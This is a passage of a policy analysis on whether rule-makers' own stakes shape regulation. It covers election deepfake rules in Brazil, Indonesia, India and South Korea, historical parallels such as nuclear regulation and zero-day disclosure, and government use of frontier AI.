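The court did restrain Flávio Bolsonaro in another case. On 22 September it ordered him to remove a deepfake video connecting Lula's son to the theft of social-security money or face a fine, according to TARDE's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026). A month earlier, Mendonça had ordered the removal of a video that used images of Flávio, as Agência Brasil's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026) reported. These orders protected and restrained the same candidate within one campaign, which is what rivals seeking mutual restraint would want from an enforcer.

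Strict rules and quick orders did not keep AI fakes out of the campaign. The fact-checking organisation Lupa counted 1,423 AI-made election posts between 16 August and late October, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). Of these, 46 percent were labelled, compared with 27 percent of American AI ads, but the comparison is rough because Lupa counted posts and the American researchers counted advertising. The main targets were Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, according to Caniato's *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* (2026).

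Campaigns also used the court against each other. By 21 October it had registered 804 technology-related cases about the presidential race, compared with 325 in 2022, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). Most ordinary cases end quickly, with an order to remove a post or a refusal. The heaviest penalties require a separate investigation into abuse of power. Lawyers for the campaigns expect rulings on the 12 investigations now open only around the 2030 election, so a president could serve most of a term before losing office over a deepfake.

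### Judges with power over political speech

Days before the runoff, the TSE barred two right-wing politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from publishing false posts until the vote, with a fine of US$20,000 per post (Morales, 2026, *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*). The order covered falsehoods in general, not only those made with AI. An American court would almost certainly reject it, because it restricts speech in advance and leaves the speaker to guess what a judge will consider false.

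Voters can't remove these judges, and one person holds some of the court's power. Souza reports that the court's order on how large platforms must prepare for the election mentions the court's president 13 times, up from three in an earlier draft. The president, Nunes Marques, decides, for example, whether to accept a platform's refusal to hand over information. He also drafted the 2026 AI rules and wrote the leading opinion on the avatar, whereas American legislators who vote for deepfake laws don't judge the cases.

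The judges also have a stake in the rules. The 2026 resolution requires platforms to remove, without waiting for a court order, false claims that discredit the electronic voting system, which the TSE runs. There are good reasons for this rule. After the 2022 election, Jair Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in the capital, many of them convinced by false stories of fraud. Prosecutors said the coup plotters had also planned to kill Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge who led the TSE during that election and when it banned deepfakes in 2024.

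Brazil's judges therefore have a stake in the rules they write. They have no campaigns in which to use deepfakes, but they can be victims of them, which could help explain why their rules are strict.

Lula won the runoff on 25 October. Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to annul the result, criticising a Supreme Court decision to keep polling stations open longer, according to Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*. He had won the avatar case but apparently still did not consider the judges impartial.

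### Indonesia's rule on flattering photographs

The Indonesian rule began when a voter, the lawyer Gugum Ridho Putra, asked the country's Constitutional Court to stop candidates from presenting heavily manipulated pictures and voices as authentic. On 2 January 2025 the court granted part of his request. According to the court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), the term "self-image" in the election law's definition of campaigning must now mean an original and recent photo of the candidate that AI has not "excessively" altered.

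Unlike most American legislators, the Indonesian judges worried about fakes that make a candidate look good, because an improved face may lead voters to choose someone they would otherwise have rejected. The judges relied on the voter's right to truthful information. The case was brought by a voter, which may explain the difference just as well as the judges' own position does.

The ruling also doesn't cover voices, specify a penalty or define "excessively". The petitioner had also asked for a duty to label manipulated material, but the judges said that would require a new rule, which they left to lawmakers. A court that can only interpret an existing law is a much weaker rule-maker than the TSE.

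The decision came after the 2024 elections, so no presidential candidate has yet campaigned under it. Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency that year, would have tested it, because his campaign used generative AI to turn the former general into a chubby-cheeked cartoon. He could have argued that nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph, and an election official would have had to decide whether that matters. The one earlier case about a candidate's looks offers little guidance. In 2019 the court rejected a complaint that Evi Apita Maya, who had won a seat in the regional chamber, had retouched her campaign photo too much.

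Indonesia's judges have also had trouble staying out of politics. In 2023 the court changed the age rules for candidates, which let the then president's son run for vice-president. The chief justice was the son's uncle, and an ethics panel removed him from that post. Analysts quoted in *Unshackled Indonesian court made pro-democracy ruling on presidential nominations possible* (Dianti, 2025) thought the court was under less political pressure by January 2025, when it abolished the threshold that parties had to meet to nominate a presidential candidate. It issued the AI ruling the same day. If the analysts are right, the court's independence changed a good deal within 15 months, although its judges were chosen the same way throughout.

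### India's advisories

India's Election Commission has broad constitutional powers to run elections, but on AI it has mostly sent parties advisories. In May 2024, during the general election, it told them to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. In January 2025 it asked for labels on AI content, and that October, before a state election in Bihar, it said a label should cover at least a tenth of the picture. The commission can reprimand politicians or briefly bar them from campaigning, but fines and prison sentences depend on other laws, the police and the courts.

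The commissioners don't run for office, but they are chosen by politicians who do. The panel that recommends them consists of the prime minister, another minister and the leader of the opposition, so the government always has two of the three votes. Parliament created this panel in 2023, months after the Supreme Court ordered one that included the chief justice.

In September 2025 the Bihar branch of the opposition Congress party posted an AI video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother appears to him in a dream and scolds him about his politics. A state high court, not the election commission, ordered its removal. Earlier that year the Delhi police opened a case against another opposition party over AI videos of Modi and his home minister. Both actions protected the governing party, but two examples are too few to show bias, and the complaints may have been justified.

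For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 people in India just after the 2024 vote, including political consultants, influencers, journalists and fact-checkers. Despite the soft rules, the creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and they often made their use of AI obvious to limit reputational and legal risk. Many of their fakes praised a candidate. One technology reporter said that AI had been "co-opted only for two purposes", voter outreach and memes.

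Consultants have an obvious reason to call their own work harmless, and the researchers recruited many participants through other participants. But the fact-checkers, who had no such reason and had expected attacks, also saw relatively few deceptive fakes. Fear of the police and of embarrassment may have restrained Indian campaigns more than the advisories did.

### South Korea's legislators

South Korea's National Assembly passed its ban in December 2023. For the last 90 days before an election, nobody may campaign with AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, even if the material is labelled. Labelled material is allowed before that period. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $7,000 to $35,000).

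Under the general election law, a winning candidate fined 1 million won or more for an election offence loses the seat. The smallest fine for a banned deepfake is 10 million won, so any winning candidate fined for one would lose the seat. Like Minnesota's legislators, who passed a forfeiture penalty, the Assembly's members voted for a rule that could remove them from office.

They also gave up a campaign tool that both main parties had used. In the 2022 presidential race, the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol campaigned with "AI Yoon", an avatar that answered voters' questions with jokes, and his rival Lee Jae-myung had an avatar too. Later that year, a fake video appeared to show Yoon, by then president, endorsing a candidate for county mayor. Both parties could therefore see how a fake might hurt them.

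This is close to the even version of the two-party example, in which both sides gain from a binding ban. The opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly and Yoon could veto its bills, so neither side could easily impose a one-sided law. The National Election Commission, which enforces the ban, also suits a bargain between the two sides because the president, the Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of its nine members.

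The commission acted on nearly 400 deepfake posts in the 2024 legislative election and on more than 10,000 in the 2025 presidential election, mostly by asking platforms to delete them. Some disputes involved the leading candidates. In 2025, the Democratic Party threatened legal action over reported plans to circulate fake videos of Lee swearing at his wife. But deleting posts by anonymous supporters is much easier than convicting a member of the Assembly, so the penalty won't really be tested until a case arises in which a member could lose their seat.

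The ban covers flattering avatars as well as attacks, which suggests that the legislature wasn't only trying to protect its members from attack. The ban may still favor incumbents, because well-known politicians can do without avatars in the last 90 days before an election, while a challenger with little money loses a cheap way to get attention.

### How much four countries can tell us

Legislators sometimes bind themselves, as South Korea's did, and bodies outside the legislature are not always strict, as India shows. We can't tell from four countries how much a rule-maker's stake usually matters, because they differ in too many other ways and are well-known cases rather than a random sample.

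Speech law is probably the most important of these differences. None of the four countries protects political speech as strongly as the United States does. South Korean courts, for example, have long accepted tight limits on when and how people may campaign. Brazil's judges wrote bans about as strict as those from South Korea's legislators, even though the two groups have different stakes. American legislators wrote very different laws from South Korea's despite having similar stakes. This suggests that speech law explains more of the strictness than who writes the rules does. India doesn't fit this pattern well, because its constitution allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech but its election commission still relied on advisories.

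Recent events matter too. Brazil's court acted after a coup attempt, and South Korea's Assembly after a fake presidential endorsement, while most American states legislated before they had seen many deepfakes in their elections. Electoral systems also affect the stakes for candidates. Brazilian and Indonesian legislative candidates compete for votes against members of their own party, so they have more rivals who might make deepfakes of them than most South Korean members, who face one main opponent in a single district.

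It would be better evidence if one country changed who writes its rules, because its speech law and electoral system would stay the same. This could happen in Brazil, where Congress can replace the TSE's deepfake rules with a statute. Its members would then be writing rules for their own campaigns. If they kept the ban on flattering deepfakes, the judges' independence would look less important than it does now. If they dropped the ban while the constitution and the technology stayed the same, self-interest would be hard to rule out as the reason.

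## What happened when earlier rule-makers had a stake in what they regulated?

Countries rarely change who writes a set of rules, but the United States did so in 1974, when Congress took the regulation of nuclear power away from the agency that promoted it. In other older cases, legislators decided how their own campaigns could phone voters, store personal data or raise money, and government bodies policed facilities that governments run. The case closest to the two-sided stake concerns software flaws, which American spies can exploit but foreign hackers can also use against Americans.

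### Legislators and their own campaigns

Politicians can still call Americans who have put their phone numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, which bars most sales calls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, set up the registry in 2003 under its Telemarketing Sales Rule. The FTC says in its guidance that the rule does not cover political solicitations "at all", because they fall outside its definition of telemarketing. A Wisconsin official similarly explained in WisContext's *Political Robocalls Still Happen Even If You're On National Do Not Call* that the law applies only to people selling property, goods or services.

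The exemption for campaign calls is older than the Do Not Call registry. The FTC drew its authority from a 1994 act against deceptive and abusive telemarketing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Telemarketing Regulation*. As with the Texas clause on federal candidates, the exemption came from an old definition. But Congress had a chance to reconsider it in September 2003, when a federal judge ruled that the FTC had no authority to run the registry. Within days, both chambers passed a bill granting that authority, by 412 votes to 8 and 95 to 0, and left campaign calls exempt.

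Defenders of the exemption for political calls usually cite free speech. A second judge blocked the registry that same week because it restricted businesses more than charities. An appeals court reversed his ruling in 2004, partly because commercial speech has weaker protection. A registry that also blocked political calls would have been much harder to defend.

Nearly everyone who could vote to end the exemption also benefits from it, because both parties raise money and turn out voters by phone. The treatment of charities suggests that free speech doesn't fully explain the exemption. Courts strongly protect charitable appeals too, yet a telemarketer who calls someone again for a charity after being asked to stop can be fined up to $53,088. Congress could probably have put the same modest duty on callers hired by campaigns.

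Legislators have been stricter about recorded calls. A 1991 law bans most robocalls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, including political ones. In 2015 Congress exempted calls to collect debts owed to the federal government. Political consultants argued that this favouritism made the whole ban unconstitutional. Unlike Judge Mendez in the California deepfake case, the Supreme Court struck down only the exemption in its 2020 ruling, so the ban still applies to politicians.

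Canada's federal parties wrote themselves an exemption from privacy law. The Liberals and Conservatives collect huge amounts of personal data on Canadians, and the federal parties have fought privacy rules together for years, according to The Hill Times' *Liberals sneak privacy law exemption into tax cut bill*. In 2024 a British Columbia court ruled that the province's privacy law applied to them. The court reasoned that the Canada Elections Act imposes so few privacy duties on parties that they can easily obey both laws, according to the CCLA, a Canadian civil liberties group.

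Mark Carney's Liberal government responded in June 2025 with a section at the end of Bill C-4, a tax-cut bill. The section exempted federal parties from provincial privacy law, retroactive to May 2000. A senator complained in the Progressive Senate Group's *Third reading of Bill C-4* that the exemption had not been in the government's election platform. Jason Woywada of the BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association told a committee that the exemption gave parties "more power and less oversight" over personal information than Canada's spy agencies have, according to a speech published by the Senate of Canada.

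The parties said they wanted to make clear that federal law overrides provincial law. This is reasonable, since a national party would otherwise have to follow different privacy rules in different provinces, but a strong federal privacy law would also have given them uniform rules. A wish for uniform rules in future also doesn't easily explain the backdating. Its defenders could say that it only confirmed what Parliament had meant all along, because the current elections act became law in May 2000. But the backdating also protected the parties from claims about what they had already done with people's data, which is the kind of advantage that Vermeule's requirement that laws apply only to the future would rule out.

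The bill's last stages offer a rough comparison between elected and appointed legislators. Canada's senators, who are appointed, amended the bill so that provincial law would apply again unless Parliament passed real privacy protections within three years. The elected House of Commons rejected the amendment in March 2026 without a recorded vote, and only one member, Elizabeth May of the Greens, spoke about it. The Senate gave way, and the bill became law within hours, as described in *Government Enacts Political Party Anti-Privacy Rules With Bill C-4 Royal Assent Sprint* (Geist, 2026). Michael Geist, a law professor, has criticized the bill, but the votes are not in dispute.

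Still, the senators' independence did not guarantee that they would resist. When the parties sought a similar exemption in 2023, the Senate voted down a time limit by 50 to 23, according to another speech in the Senate of Canada. The court ruling in between may also have changed some senators' minds.

The American case that went to the Supreme Court concerned the "Millionaire's Amendment" of 2002, in which Congress changed the limits on donations. The amendment applied when a House candidate spent a lot of personal money, with a threshold of $350,000, according to FIRE's *DAVIS v. FEC*. The opponent could then accept donations at triple the normal limit of $2,300, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *A Priceless Opinion*. The rich candidate's donors were still limited to $2,300.

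Supporters wanted to help candidates who could not spend large sums of their own money on their campaigns. A lower court accepted that reason, finding that the gap between rich and ordinary candidates was "dangerous to the perception of electoral fairness", according to a Federal Election Commission case summary. Justice Antonin Scalia had suggested a less generous reading in 2003. Challengers often spend their own money, while incumbents tend to have large sums left over from earlier fundraising. Congress gave relief to candidates facing self-funded opponents, but not to those facing opponents with leftover funds.

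The law's details weaken Scalia's charge a little. To determine whether a candidate had crossed the threshold, the law subtracted half of the opponent's lead in ordinary fundraising, so an incumbent with plenty of donors had to wait longer for the higher limit. But Jack Davis, who challenged the law, fits Scalia's description well. He was a businessman who had spent more than $1 million of his own money running against a sitting Republican congressman in New York.

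In June 2008 the Supreme Court ruled for Davis by 5 votes to 4. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the majority found that the amendment violated the First Amendment because no compelling interest justified it. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that candidates have different strengths, including wealth, fame and a well-known family name, and that Congress should not decide which of these may help win an election. The dissenters replied that the law silenced nobody, since Davis could spend as much as he liked.

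The ruling struck down a rule that may have protected incumbents, but its reasoning did not depend on that effect. Alito's argument would apply equally to a law that helped poor challengers against rich incumbents.

### An agency that promoted nuclear power

In 1954 Congress allowed American companies to own nuclear reactors for the first time. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. The commission also made the country's nuclear weapons. Combining these jobs made some sense at the time, because few people outside the commission understood reactors, much of the knowledge was secret, and there was hardly any industry to regulate.

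Critics soon had examples of the AEC putting promotion ahead of safety. In 1956 it approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. Trade unions sued and lost. In 1965 the commission shelved an update to the study of reactor accidents it had published in 1957. The update's worst case was much more severe, and the public did not see it until 1973. By then a federal appeals court had ruled, in a 1971 case about a Maryland plant, that the commission's approach to environmental reviews made a "mockery" of the law, and some of the AEC's own researchers had testified that they doubted its emergency cooling rules.

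A separate regulator might have made some of the same decisions. Part of the Fermi reactor's fuel did melt in 1966, but nobody was hurt, and both sides could claim this proved them right. The shelved study is better evidence of a conflict of interest, because an agency responsible only for safety would have had much less reason to withhold a frightening estimate.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while another agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, handled research and weapons work. The conflict of interest was only part of the motive. After the oil embargo of 1973, the White House also wanted to bring energy research together.

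There is little evidence that the split itself made regulation stricter. The NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff and rulebook, and the AEC had already begun to change before the split. Its chairman James Schlesinger told the industry in 1971 not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles, and the AEC tightened the cooling rules in 1973. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, more than four years after the split. Safety rules became much stricter after the accident, which probably contributed more to the change than the reorganisation did.

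The weapons plants are another useful comparison because the split did not put them under the NRC. The Department of Energy continued to both run these sites and oversee their safety. Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, called the department's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. Commercial reactors under the NRC left nothing comparable. But the weapons plants did dirtier work, in secret and in a hurry, and much of their waste dates from before 1974, so we can't attribute the whole difference to who regulated them.

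Splitting an agency can also create a new bias. An NRC official takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for cheap electricity, and so has a reason to ask for another safety study whether or not it is worth the cost. Supporters of nuclear power have complained about this for decades. The AEC at least had to consider both the risks and the benefits, although the record above suggests that it often weighed them badly.

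### Governments as polluters

Government pollution is common enough to study statistically. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public and private facilities under two American laws that apply to both. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11 percent of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 percent of them public. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. About 89 percent of these utilities were public.

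The comparison adjusted for the type of facility, its past violations, local income and poverty, and differences between states and years. In effect, it examined whether public hospitals broke the rules more often than similar private ones, and what happened to them when they did.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 1 percentage point more likely (9% above the average rate) | Yes |
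| Breaking core clean-air rules | 1 percentage point more likely (20% above the average rate) | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 0.02 more per year (14% of the average) | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 0.18 more per year (29% of the average) | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
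| Formal action for a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones on all four measures. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the result for fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that significance matters less because they had records for nearly every facility rather than a sample. But chance also affects which facilities have a bad year, so a small difference could be due to chance even in a complete set of records.

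Their explanation starts from the idea that a facility complies when complying costs less than the penalties and other losses it can expect from a violation. A private water company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but the manager of a city utility has to persuade elected officials to raise water bills, which they hate doing. The city utility also loses less by breaking the rules, since it won't lose customers or investors, and its political allies may get the penalty overturned.

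Regulators have reasons to go easy on public bodies. A fine on a city utility is ultimately paid by the people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing the utility would leave them without water. A threat to close the US Navy, one of the study's examples, is even less believable. A public body may also get the law changed. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, kept losing in court over the environmental harm from its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam.

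Public hospitals and utilities may also violate the rules more often because they serve poorer places or run older equipment, and data on the surrounding county can't fully adjust for that. When Konisky and Teodoro added all the other kinds of large facility covered by the Clean Air Act, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the wider group mixed very different businesses. An earlier study of drinking water, by Wallsten and Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro read its results as broadly consistent with their own.

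Most of these facilities belong to cities and counties, while federal and state officials enforce the laws. These officials are regulating a different government from their own, so they have less at stake than legislators who regulate their own campaigns. Yet they seem to treat public bodies somewhat more leniently than private owners, even though the law holds both to the same standards. Most state deepfake laws also set the same rules for officeholders and challengers, but prosecutors may not enforce them equally.

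In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation. He said private ownership can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. Instead of privatising public facilities, he said, governments could give them stronger incentives and more help to comply.

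### Software flaws that a government can use or fix

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A government that finds one can use it to break into a foreign ministry's computers. It can instead tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, including the foreign ministry. If the government stays silent, someone else may find the flaw and use it to attack that government's own citizens.

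Americans saw this risk in 2017. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic spying agency, had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. Hackers stole its tool for doing so and published it online. Within weeks, criminals had used the tool to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

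The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, from Zetter Zero Day, gives the fullest description. An agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, the review board votes.

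If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year. If criminals or a foreign government start using a flaw the board has kept secret, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies may use the flaw or warning only selected organisations.

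The board includes the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the Justice Department, which all have uses for such flaws. It also includes the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State, which have more reason to want them fixed. But even the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them, according to *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), an article by Michael Daniel, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, and Jason Healey of Columbia University.

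This is in principle a better arrangement than most legislatures have for deepfakes, because people who represent the government's competing interests have to argue with each other before a decision. It began badly, though. The government created the process in 2010, but until 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and did so internally. The process became public in 2014, when the government was denying reports that the NSA had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic.

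Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board for a decision if they bought it under a confidentiality agreement or got it from a foreign government under certain arrangements. They must still report these flaws to the board's chair, but signing a confidentiality agreement is an obvious way for a seller and an agency to keep a flaw secret if they both want to.

The dispute over the board's balance is hard to settle because the government publishes so little. Officials have long said they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review, and rules issued in 2017 state that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document from the office that coordinates US intelligence, gives the first count. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, of which 29 were new to the process and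 10 were flaws it had decided to keep in an earlier year. The page doesn't give the number kept, and it doesn't give the number software makers later fixed because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

A rough calculation shows why critics want more. If the 29 new disclosures were 90 percent of the new flaws reviewed, the board kept only about three. But it also released ten old flaws that year, which is everything it would have kept in more than three years at that rate. That could have happened, perhaps because earlier years brought in more flaws, but the board may also have been keeping more than officials implied.

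Katie Moussouris, a security executive who used to work at Microsoft, inferred that each time those ten had come up for review before, the board must have decided that the risk had not risen enough to stop using them. Senator Ron Wyden released the document, and one of his aides complained that the public can't tell how often the agencies that attack outvote the agencies that defend.

Even a fair-minded board would find these decisions difficult. Suppose that keeping a flaw for a year is worth *v* to the country's spies, that an attack using it would cost the country *h*, and that the chance of such an attack in that year is *p*. Keeping the flaw then makes sense only if

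*v* > *p* × *h*

The agencies that want to use the flaw know *v* best, and they have a strong incentive to overestimate it. Moussouris argues that nobody can measure *h* well, since even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices and bank machines contain a given piece of its code. Hospitals and banks would suffer much of that harm but have no seat on the board.

The remaining number, *p*, depends on how often other people find the same flaw. In 2017, the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders found about 6 percent of one collection of secret flaws each year, and that such flaws typically survived for about seven years. At that rate, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within seven years is 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 percent. Not everyone who finds a flaw will use it in an attack, so *p* would be lower than the rate of discovery.

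AI is probably making that old estimate too low. It could speed up the discovery of flaws and shrink the supply that governments rely on, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026). If rivals are more likely to find a flaw soon, *p* goes up and the case for disclosure gets stronger. But a spy agency that expects its secret flaws to expire sooner might want to keep more in reserve. Daniel and Healey argue that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI will find.

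A president could make such changes, in either direction, without asking Congress. Andi Wilson of the think tank New America warned in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that any administration could rewrite the process "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has since put only the reporting requirement into law. Healey told Zetter Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration, which wants more offensive hacking, keeping flaws by default and disclosing them only when there was a reason to.

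In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to work with the NSA and others to set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse, with voluntary help from the AI industry, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Companies that report flaws there will want to know whether the NSA may use those flaws before a fix is ready.

### Who was missing, and which cases we hear about

Nearly all of these rule-makers had a respectable reason for what they did, and several were probably sincere. The people harmed by their decisions mostly had no vote on them. Canadian voters could not stop the parties from exempting themselves, and hospitals could not ask the NSA to report a flaw they did not know about. Rich challengers did better because they could sue and the First Amendment happened to protect what they wanted to do.

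Deepfake laws differ from most of these cases because the rule-makers can be victims as well as beneficiaries. A member of Parliament loses little when a rival party stores a voter's address, so the Canadian parties had no reason to restrain each other. The board in the software process also represents both interests, but its members are agencies with lasting roles, whereas a legislator may change position on deepfakes after one bad election.

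Somebody also had a reason to write about these cases. Agencies that promote an industry and regulate it well rarely prompt hearings, and neither do legislatures that apply a rule to themselves. Congress applied such rules to itself in 1995, when it ended many of its own exemptions from workplace laws, including those on discrimination and overtime pay. A collection of scandals would make having a stake in the rules look more harmful than it usually is, even if every story were accurate.

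Konisky and Teodoro largely avoid this problem because they included ordinary facilities whether or not anyone had complained about them. Theirs is the only case here with a proper comparison group. The effects they found are much smaller than we would expect from the AEC's history, but the regulators' stake was also milder.

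## How do governments that use frontier AI write the rules for it?

Governments use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, in their armies, intelligence agencies and offices, but foreign armies and criminals can use the same technology against them. An AI model that sorts intelligence reports helps a whole ministry, whichever party runs it, whereas a deepfake may help one politician win a seat. If governments' stake in frontier AI affects the rules, we would expect to see the effect mainly in how the rules treat armies and intelligence agencies.

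### How much the US government uses

The Pentagon's technology office announced the department's main contracts with frontier AI companies on 14 July 2025, in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. Spending the full $800 million in a single year would take less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion.

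The sums understate how much the military depends on these systems. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying solely on one model, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By then the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the platform's first five months, according to the department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department.

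The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

Civilian agencies buy AI too. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, to offer Claude to all three branches for $1. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had joined the agency's list of approved suppliers in July, which let every federal office buy its products. A company charging $1 presumably hopes to win customers who will pay more later. The offer also lets members of Congress and judges use the technology they make decisions about.

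Some officials already write rules with AI. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written. By early 2026 the Transportation Department was planning to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Faster drafting is a small benefit and seems an unlikely reason to regulate Google leniently. The benefit could matter more once officials rely on a tool every day, because a strict rule that took the tool away would make their own work harder.

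### Suppliers who advise their customer

The Pentagon's contracts cover advice as well as software. The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to brief the department on where AI is heading, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and take part in simulated crises with its staff. They also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future products. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies know best what is coming and can help the military avoid "strategic surprise".

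Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest. She argued that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Her complaint is about ordinary regulatory capture.

The companies don't control all the testing, though. The California court found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department uses it, and that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Khlaaf had warned, in an article republished by the AI Now Institute, that research and development contracts might not require any testing or risk assessment. The 2025 awards were for prototypes, so her warning could apply to them. The public can't easily check because the government keeps most of the test results secret.

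### Rules that stop at national security

Three major sets of rules on AI leave out much of what armies and intelligence agencies do.

| Rule | What it leaves out | Official reason | Critics' objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and international law governs warfare | A government can avoid the Act by calling a use national security |
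| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | National defence entirely; national security where a state chooses | The organisation's founding statute excludes defence | Each state judges its own case |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | National security systems; other uses if the agency grants a waiver | Other rules cover national security, and some agency work can't wait | The agency that wants the system decides whether to excuse it |

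The EU exemption grew during negotiations. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. In 2022 the member states' governments in the Council of the EU added defence and national security, and the final law kept the addition. So the wider exemption came from the governments that run the intelligence agencies, as the self-interest explanation would predict.

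They also relied on the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that a government doesn't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and other civil-liberties groups cited that case law when they opposed the exemption. The governments would hardly have needed such a broad exemption if the treaty already put all these uses outside EU law. The exemption covers private contractors as well as state agencies, which the treaty's wording doesn't obviously require.

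The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a police force uses a system built for spies to investigate burglaries, the Act applies. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public still has its duties under the Act when an army buys the same model.

The Act's penalties are lighter for public bodies. A company that uses AI in a way the Act forbids can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an EU institution that does the same, the limit is €1.5 million, and each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined. Konisky and Teodoro's study of polluters suggests this leniency may not be self-serving, since taxpayers end up paying such fines. Public bodies, unlike most private users, must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

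The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. Like the Texas clause on federal candidates, the convention's exclusion of defence takes its wording from a much older text, in this case the organisation's 1949 statute. The national security clause was a new choice, and it lets states leave national security activities outside the convention, though they must still respect international human rights law.

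Otherwise, the convention is stricter with governments than with companies. It covers public authorities and anyone acting for them, but lets each state choose whether to apply the same duties to other private users or address them another way. Governments that only wanted to protect their own use of AI would not have written it this way. But human-rights treaties normally bind states first, so this may reflect custom more than a willingness by governments to restrict themselves.

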